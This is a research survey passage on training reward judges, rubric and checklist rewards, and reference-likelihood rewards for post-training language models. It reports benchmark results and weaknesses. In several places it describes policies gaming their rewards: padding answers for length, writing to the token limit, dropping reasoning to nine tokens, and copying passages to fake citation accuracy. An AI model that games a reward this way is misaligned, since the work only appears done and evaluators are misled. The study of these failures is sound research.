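Scores given to answers separately are comparable only if the judge applies the same standards to every answer. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) had a judge write its criteria from the prompt alone and reuse them for all the answers. Compared with writing new criteria for each answer, this raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, 1.0 point with four and 1.5 points with six. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the number of answers may not be the only reason the gains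 differ.

### Training a generative judge

The most direct way to train a generative judge is supervised learning, which makes the correct verdict more likely for each labeled example. Another is imitation, in which the judge also learns to reproduce reasoning that led to a correct verdict. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares these with a scalar model and with its own method, using the same roughly 9,800 preference pairs. That method first imitates 707 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then learns from both correct and incorrect judgments through DPO or GRPO. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

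| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Supervised on verdicts | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Imitation of correct reasoning | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The methods' ranking depends considerably on the starting model. Training on verdicts improved Qwen but made Llama much worse. Think-J came first on both, but on Llama it beat the scalar model by only 0.2 points and trailed it 77.8 to 91.8 in the benchmark's reasoning category. The comparison also slightly favors Think-J, because its figures are the better result of the two training methods.

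Preference data rarely explains why one answer is better, so developers train the judge to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, keeping only the samples whose verdict matches the label. This filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because a guess passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues improved the explanations by showing a reference solution to the model that wrote them, and left the solution out when training the judge. However, Liu and colleagues found that a model told which answer was best sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

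Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at length. They had the open model QwQ-32B assess each pair ten times, trained the judge on the longest assessment that reached the right verdict, and then applied reinforcement learning. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for distraction by style, the judge scored 75.1%, against 68.3% for a scalar model trained on the same 6,000 pairs. A judge trained on short human explanations scored 68.1%, even with a majority vote over 16 judgments. Those 16 judgments used about 1,500 tokens in total and Think-RM's single judgment used about 1,800, so one long judgment was more accurate than many short ones of similar total length.

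Huang and colleagues observed that longer reasoning did not necessarily make their judge more accurate. Similarly, reinforcement learning shortened Think-RM's judgments on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800 with almost no change in accuracy.

**Reinforcement learning** treats the judge as a policy whose verdict a program can check against a known label. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair of responses, and GRPO reinforces those that reach the right verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues produced 22,000 labeled pairs without human annotators. For ordinary requests, the worse response was a model's answer to an altered version of the prompt, and for mathematics it was an answer with a wrong result.

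Hu and colleagues trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, using labels that show which answer in a pair is better. The judge scores each answer twice. The reward for an assessment of the better answer is the fraction of the worse answer's scores that its score beats. If the better answer gets 7 and 5.5 and the worse one gets 6 and 5, the reward is 1 for the 7 and 0.5 for the 5.5. The resulting 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.4% across five benchmarks, and 80.2% when it used the mean of four scores.

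All these rewards depend on the verdict and ignore the argument for it. A judge that prefers the complete proof because it is longer earns as much as one that found the unjustified division in the other proof. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with a second model, trained on human critiques, that lists the points a good critique should cover and checks each one. If the judge's critique gets *m* points right, misses *u* and misstates *e*, its quality is

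$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one has a *q* of 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is 1 plus a weighted share of *q* if the verdict is correct, and zero if it is wrong, however good the critique. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques, and the second model applied the same kind of check to the other 48,000.

For a 12-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 67.4% with ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. GPT-5.5 also compared the judge's critiques with human ones. Without the critique reward, 25.8% of correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 17.1% with the full method. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge found the actual error.

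Other methods still leave the reasoning ungraded. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a judge before using it to train a policy. Several frontier models grade each answer, and the judge earns rewards for matching their median grade on each criterion. Taking the median reduces the effect of one model's mistake but preserves errors that most of the models share.

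Companies that release model weights have made different choices about judge models. Gnani.AI has experimented with a pairwise judge, while DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for R1. The DeepSeek-GRM paper lists online reinforcement learning as future work, so it doesn't show which judges DeepSeek uses for its released models.

### How judges do on long answers

Most of these benchmarks use fairly short answers. *Long-form RewardBench* covers longer ones in five subtasks: open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The preferred answers average about 3,200 tokens and the rejected ones 2,700.

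For the first four subtasks, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored answers from more than 15 models. The researchers grouped one answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the first answer beat each of the others. A judge must pick that answer from the four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the reasoning subtask, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution. The table shows selected results, in percent.

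| Judge | Type | Overall | Questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | Scalar | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | Scalar | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
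| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current judges. The scores do show that a small scalar model could compete with much larger generative ones. Its overall lead came from the open-ended questions, where only one other model, from the same Skywork series, scored above 62%. This advantage may come more from the series' training data than from its design. The paper concludes that generative models are better at judging reasoning, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clear lead. The other generative judges scored between 70% and 80%, which overlaps with the scalar models' range.

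GPT-4o supplied the first round of scores, but when it had to pick the best of four answers directly, it agreed with the final labels only 47% to 60% of the time. Its judgments evidently depend heavily on how the task is set up, which is a reason to be cautious about the labels.

Generative judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately than when they chose among four. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%, mainly because they often gave several answers the same score and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Judges fine-tuned on pairs had trouble following the new formats. One 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE, gave invalid output for 46.7% of the sets when scoring answers separately and 23.3% when choosing among four.

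A separate test varied the length of answers and the position of their errors. The researchers generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted about one false or harmful passage per thousand tokens. Each was paired with an answer that had true or harmless passages in the same places. GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as the answers grew, and was lowest for errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model lost less accuracy with length, but was more accurate on errors near the end. If the same patterns hold for proofs, both judges would have trouble with an unjustified division halfway through. However, the test included no mathematical reasoning and only these two judges.

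Training on longer answers tended to improve the generative judges but made little difference to the scalar ones.

### Preferences for length and style

Judges can also favor an answer because it is long. The preferred answers in *Long-form RewardBench* are longer on average in all five subtasks. For open-ended questions, they average 1,463 tokens, against 1,013 for the other answers. The researchers argue that detail is a virtue in long answers, but a judge that simply preferred length would still gain some accuracy on this benchmark.

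Hong and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained one policy with a short-reasoning judge and another with Think-RM, then had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with a baseline's. The first policy won 40.3% of the comparisons and the second 47.2%, but the second policy's answers were 17% longer. After a correction for length, the win rates were 31.9% and 31.6%. Longer answers accounted for the whole seven-point lead, and a judge that shared GPT-4's preference for them would reward a policy for padding.

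A judge's preference for its own style is harder to isolate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped label *Long-form RewardBench*, and models from both families wrote some of its answers. If either labeler favored writing like its own, the benchmark would count that preference as correct.

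## Scoring long answers with rubrics

A judge that gives a whole answer a single score must choose its own criteria, and the answer's length or style can influence that choice. A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance for one prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. Analytic rubrics score broad qualities such as clarity, while each item in an atomic rubric checks only whether the answer does one particular thing. Rubrics used as training rewards are mostly atomic, so the judge makes a series of narrow judgments about each answer.

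### From criteria to a reward

A person or, more often, a language model writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight. The judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

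Here *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* meets criterion *j*, and 0 otherwise. In this version, criteria about faults are worded as things to avoid, so an answer earns the criterion's weight by avoiding the fault.

Suppose someone describes chest pain during exercise and asks what to do. The rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urges the person to get medical help promptly | 5 |
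| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 3 |
| Explains possible causes in plain words | 2 |
| Avoids recommending a drug dose (penalty) | 2 |

An answer that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 9/12, or 0.75. Recommending a dose lowers the score to 7/12, or 0.58.

The other common convention, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls standard, gives faults negative weights and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. The same two answers then score 5/10 and 7/10. In GRPO, the two conventions are equivalent unless an answer's penalties outweigh its credits. For any one prompt, the second scale is a stretched and shifted copy of the first, so every advantage stays the same, except that the standard formula raises negative totals to zero.

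A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing a major criterion by meeting minor ones. An answer that meets every criterion except urging the person to get help also scores 7/12, and a policy can learn to exploit this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

### Medical and scientific answers

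Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. Rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and the researchers weighted each criterion by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric includes criteria for using the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents and explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first.

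The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers per prompt for GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The researchers tested two ways of using the rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and the formula combines the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. The researchers compared both methods with three simpler rewards: a rating from 1 to 10 without criteria, a rating against the reference answer, and a fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt.

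Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the rating without criteria, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, is more trustworthy.

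A second experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without criteria | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9 |

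Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced most of the improvement over the plain rating. Turning the reference into criteria added another 4.2 points. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference did no better than a rating against a reference, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better.

The weights seem to matter less than the criteria. Training on the full rubric gave a score of 37.2. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, while removing the importance labels from the full rubric raised it to 38.8. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed, changed only how they were weighted and grouped, and also found no consistent gain.

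Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting which errors a policy will make. Unclear wording may be another reason. In the published bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, so a judge that took it literally would credit an answer for the omission.

The success of implicit aggregation complicates the case for narrow judgments, because the best judge gave one overall rating, and its advantage came from having criteria to look for. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Its judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The judge also rates the whole answer separately, since marking criteria one by one can miss how the parts fit together. Programs check explicit constraints such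 as word limits. Training four policies with this reward raised their average scores on five writing and instruction-following benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter less. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, the policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. The gain from rubrics was largest with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters.

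### Checklists for everyday requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. The researchers added one general question about staying on topic and using a suitable tone to every checklist, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

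The large model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They then took a weighted average across items and treated the answer with the higher average as the better of the two. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO.

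The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the better answer: an overall rating by the same large model, also averaged over 25 samples, and Skywork, a scalar reward model. InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval contain general requests.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
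| Overall rating | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The most informative comparison is with the overall rating, which uses the same judge and number of samples but no checklist. Training on that rating made the policy slightly worse on all four benchmarks. The paper's title overstates the result against reward models, since Skywork did better on both sets of general requests, including by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Checklists had their clearest advantage on instructions with many specific requirements, which are also the easiest to write a checklist for.

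The FollowBench score was 75.3 when the large model wrote checklists from the instruction and flawed answers, but 72.8 when it wrote them from the instruction alone.

Scoring items separately worked well for Viswanathan and colleagues, but in *Rubrics as Rewards* it did worse than an overall rating guided by the criteria. The difference may arise because an average of 25 scores contains more information than a single yes or no. The two studies also used different tasks and algorithms, and Viswanathan and colleagues did not test an overall rating guided by the checklist, so it is still unclear how best to combine item scores.

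### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria, but they are expensive. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had people write rubrics for 1,500 general training prompts and 1,864 expert ones in science and mathematics. The general rubrics averaged 10 criteria and the expert rubrics 18. Policies trained on these rubrics beat policies trained on model-written ones on seven of nine measures. Four of those measures came from the study's own test prompts, whose rubrics were also written by people, which may favor human criteria. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't use such rubrics, the win rate was 46.4% with human-written training rubrics and 39.5% with model-written ones.

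This seems to conflict with the HealthBench experiment, in which model-written rubrics did slightly better than the physicians', probably because the models had reference answers to work from. Criteria written for the specific prompt seem to work best, whoever writes them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics were more accurate at identifying the better of two answers when they were specific to the prompt.

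In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts without human writers. First, models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were each given a prompt, a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics, and wrote criteria for the prompt. A model then merged the sets and removed duplicates. Finally, it was given two high-scoring answers and added harder criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For a programming task, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about unusual inputs and running time. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each.

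A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these rubrics scored 66.2 on HealthBench. When GPT-5.1 alone wrote the rubrics from a simple request, the score was 60.9. Adding principles and sample answers raised it to 63.8, merging several models' criteria raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria brought it to 66.2. In another test, the team kept the questions from the older medical dataset in *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics, and the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of that gain probably comes from using stronger models to write the criteria, since a simple request to GPT-5.1 already gave 60.9, though on a different set of prompts.

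Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the policy on GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics raised its HealthBench score to 69.3, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, a much larger model. But the science version of the trained policy scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5. Rubric training evidently taught the small model to write good medical answers without giving it GPT-5's general scientific ability.

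Li and colleagues also tried adding penalties to the rubrics, which lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Replacing the 120-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one had a larger effect, reducing the score to 60.3.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the advantages. Fixed criteria also miss faults that nobody anticipated. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide whose rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same full score as one that doesn't.

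OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, OnlineRubrics adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric for that prompt.

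The researchers support this with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause. Let *g*<sub>U</sub> be the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter update, under a complete rubric, and *g*<sub>R</sub> the gradient under the actual one. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}|w_j|$$

The first factor depends on the policy, and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria, so halving that weight halves the largest possible error. The bound assumes that the judge marks every criterion correctly and that the weights are right, so it does not show that adding a doubtful criterion helps.

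In the table, the AlpacaEval scores are win rates, before and after a correction for length, for policies trained on the general prompts. The GPQA-Diamond scores are accuracies for policies trained on the expert prompts.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
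| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better than criteria drawn from single answers on every measure, which supports the idea that a model finds faults more easily by comparison. The human-written rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the win rate corrected for length. Most criteria ask for an answer to include something, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. The new criteria did raise the corrected win rate, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points.

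### Evolving rubrics for research reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy that looks up web pages and papers, then writes a report with citations. The model writing the criteria may not know the facts that a good report should contain, so they gave it search results. Before training, GPT-4.1 read the results for each question and wrote an initial rubric, which stayed in use throughout training.

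During training, GPT-4.1 also read each group of reports, including the material the policy had found, and proposed new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded useful findings that the rubric did not yet cover. Negative ones penalized faults such as copying passages word for word to make citations look more accurate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The system discarded new criteria on which all the reports scored the same and kept a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores had the largest standard deviation.

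This selection keeps the criteria that still separate answers. It can also keep unreliable ones, because a criterion that the judge marks as met or unmet at random, with equal probability, varies as much as one that half the reports truly meet.

After initial training on about 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5, the policy averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks of long research answers. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 65.6, close to OpenAI's Deep Research (64.9) and GPT-5 with search (65.8), though some of the other systems' scores come from samples of 100 questions. These were leading systems in 2025 and have since been overtaken.

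Evolving the criteria accounts for only a small part of the gain. Training with the initial rubrics alone came within two points of the full method, although the gap widened as training went on. Basing rubrics on search results also helped. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, the average started at 54.7 and after 500 steps reached 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without searching, and 56.7 with rubrics based on search results.

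The method also worked without a stronger judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the average rose from 53.9 to 58.3 in 1,000 steps. With the GPT models, it reached 59.6.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adapts the rubric to what the policy can do. The policy writes some answers when given the rubric and others without it. The difference between them shows which criteria the policy can already meet when it has the rubric, and the method uses this to adjust the rubric.

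### Research plans and expert readers

Most of these results come from benchmarks that a model grades. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) also asked experts to read the answers. Their policy receives a research goal and writes a plan for reaching it. Carrying out thousands of plans to test them would be too slow, so the researchers took their grading criteria from published papers. For each paper, a language model stated the problem the scientists had faced as a research goal, wrote 15 criteria for a sound plan and summarized the paper's own solution. A second model kept the ten best criteria. The machine-learning training set contains 6,872 of these goals.

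The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was given the criteria and the reference solution, which made judging a plan easier than writing one. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying choices and avoiding needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. All criteria had equal weight, and plans longer than 750 words lost a full point, because early runs had produced much longer plans.

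Both the goal-specific criteria and the guidelines improved the results. In tests with a smaller policy, graded by Claude 4 Sonnet, the untrained model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria and the trained model's met 29.7%. Training without the goal-specific criteria gave 20.9%, and training without the guidelines gave 19.8%. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the reference solutions reduced the figure to 3.4%.

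For the main evaluation, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the 30-billion-parameter policy before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with up to 45 minutes per comparison. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's plan.

| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
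| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

On goals where all three experts agreed, the trained policy won 31 to 2, but the average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, which suggests that a model can extract sensible rubrics from papers. These expert judgments are stronger evidence than a benchmark score, although nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

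The losses on clarity and feasibility are consistent with how the reward works. A plan gains credit for each requirement it covers, and an extra step lowers the score only if the judge flags it. One guideline was that plans should be efficient, but the judge applied it badly. As training went on, the judge's efficiency ratings rose while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell.

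## Anchoring the reward to reference answers and evidence

A judge with a rubric still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and it can misjudge the same criterion every time. Developers can rely less on the judge by tying the reward to something outside it, such as a reference answer, retrieved sources or an existing document.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest check matches the policy's final answer against a known one, but fixed rules reject many correct answers. In a physics example from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based check marked 4.9 N·m wrong against a reference answer of 4.9 J, although a joule is a newton-meter. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier for such cases, using candidate answers and labels from Google's Gemini 2.0. Given the question, the reference and the policy's short answer,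 the verifier generates reasoning about whether the two answers are equivalent, then outputs true or false.

An accepted answer earns 1 point, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference answer's. Training with this reward on questions from a set of about 230,000 across many fields raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 51.6 to 62.8.

The verifier was not very accurate outside mathematics. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label answers to 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts, then measured how well each reward ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the verifier scored 0.69 on general prompts and fixed rules scored 0.61. On mathematical prompts, the verifier scored 0.92 and the rules 0.95. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), verification is difficult partly because whether two answers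 are equivalent can depend on assumptions the question doesn't state.

This verifier compares only short final answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to longer texts with PrefBERT, a scorer with only 150 million parameters. PrefBERT reads a reference and an answer as one text and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its 19,000 training examples each contain a reference, an answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and trained PrefBERT to predict them.

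They then used PrefBERT as the reward for a 3-billion-parameter policy on explanations, general instructions and writing tasks, with reference answers averaging 185 words. The table compares it with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two older measures of similarity to a reference. ROUGE-L matches words in the same order, while BERTScore compares embeddings. The table also includes a 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model that doesn't use a reference, and fine-tuning on the references themselves. The percentages are the share of answers that scored at least 4 out of 5.

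| Training | GPT-4 as grader | Human graders | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| Scalar reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |

The scalar model's reward rose with length, and the policy soon wrote as much as the token limit allowed. GPT-4 rated those answers highly, but the human graders did not. PrefBERT avoided this problem and got the highest human ratings. However, the graders were four of the paper's authors, though they did not know which model had written each answer. PrefBERT's average human rating was also only slightly higher than ROUGE-L's, 3.36 to 3.31. That 3.36 is lower than PrefBERT's average on each of the three datasets it combines, so the published figures can't all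 be right. Formatting may explain some of the preference for PrefBERT, since 81% of its policy's answers used Markdown, compared with 29% of the starting model's.

Fine-tuning on the reference answers did worst, probably in part because many of them were casual Reddit posts. The references were still useful for scoring, because PrefBERT rewards only the kinds of similarity to a reference that were associated with high ratings in its training data.

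Reference-based judging is weakest when a good answer differs from the reference. A proof that uses another method may share few sentences with the reference, and PrefBERT isn't given the question, so it has little else to judge the proof by. A stronger judge could follow the new argument, but having a reference doesn't guarantee that it will. A correct solution did not help GPT-5 detect the flawed olympiad proofs described earlier. If no reference exists, a judge can write its own answer first, but then it grades other answers against any mistakes it made.

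### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Another method needs a reference but no separate judge. The policy writes its reasoning *z*, and a program puts the reference answer *y*\* in place of the policy's own answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference after that reasoning:

$$r(x,z)=\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x,z)$$

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriFree, which rewards reasoning by the probability the policy then gives to the reference answer. If the correct answer is 6, the reward might be 0.8 after sound reasoning and 0.05 after reasoning that arrives at 7. They prove that if only one string counts as correct, the average update is the same as with an exact-match reward. The updates are also no noisier, because the policy doesn't have to sample an answer. The method also trains the policy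 to write the reference answer, weighted by the same probability, so it does little to teach the policy to give the right answer after bad reasoning.

VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score from 59.8 to 67.2, compared with 65.9 when General-Reasoner's verifier was used. With a different starting model, Yu and colleagues found that General-Reasoner did better, averaging 52.0 over seven benchmarks to VeriFree's 49.4.

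Zhou and colleagues trained only on references shorter than seven tokens. Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward very sensitive to a single unlikely word, and a longer reference is likelier to contain one. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Their method, RLPR, therefore uses the average. It then subtracts *b*(*x*), the same average when the policy gives no reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

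$$r(x,z)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{1}{|y^{*}|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(y^{*}_t\mid x,z,y^{*}_{<t})-b(x)\right)$$

If *b*(*x*) is 0.40, the two rewards in the example are 0.14 and 0.15. As with the two rubric formulas, this shift changes GRPO's advantages only when the formula raises a negative result to zero.

RLPR averaged 53.6 on the seven benchmarks, 1.0 point above training with fixed rules on the same data. Replacing the average with the product lowered its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

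References of hundreds of tokens are much harder to use. If a policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is about 7 in 10 billion, but its logarithm is a manageable −21. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on about 50,000 written proofs. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower perplexity means the policy predicts the reference proofs better.

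| Reward | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability of the whole proof | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The policy learned nothing when rewarded with the whole-proof probability. With the log-probability, it did as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but only because it stopped reasoning. Only nine tokens remained, including formatting. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability, which may be why the reasoning began to shrink. With a KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning, the reasoning stayed long but the results got worse. The researchers note that an earlier study eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers with about ten times as much training. Perplexity also measures only how well the policy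 predicts someone else's proofs, not whether its own are correct.

Long reasoning causes a separate problem, even when the reference is short. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that as reasoning grew longer, the rewards for reasoning that led to correct and incorrect answers moved closer together. Rewards also varied less within each group, and GRPO magnifies small differences when that variation is low. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' earlier finding of almost no correlation between reward and length, because the average reward can stay the same while its spread narrows.

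Kao and colleagues also offer a proof that the rewards converge, but it assumes that the part of the reward specific to each piece of reasoning becomes nearly equal across samples. This nearly assumes the conclusion, so their measurements are better evidence. To address the problem, they select prompts less likely to cause it and penalize unnecessarily long reasoning. Their method beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points.

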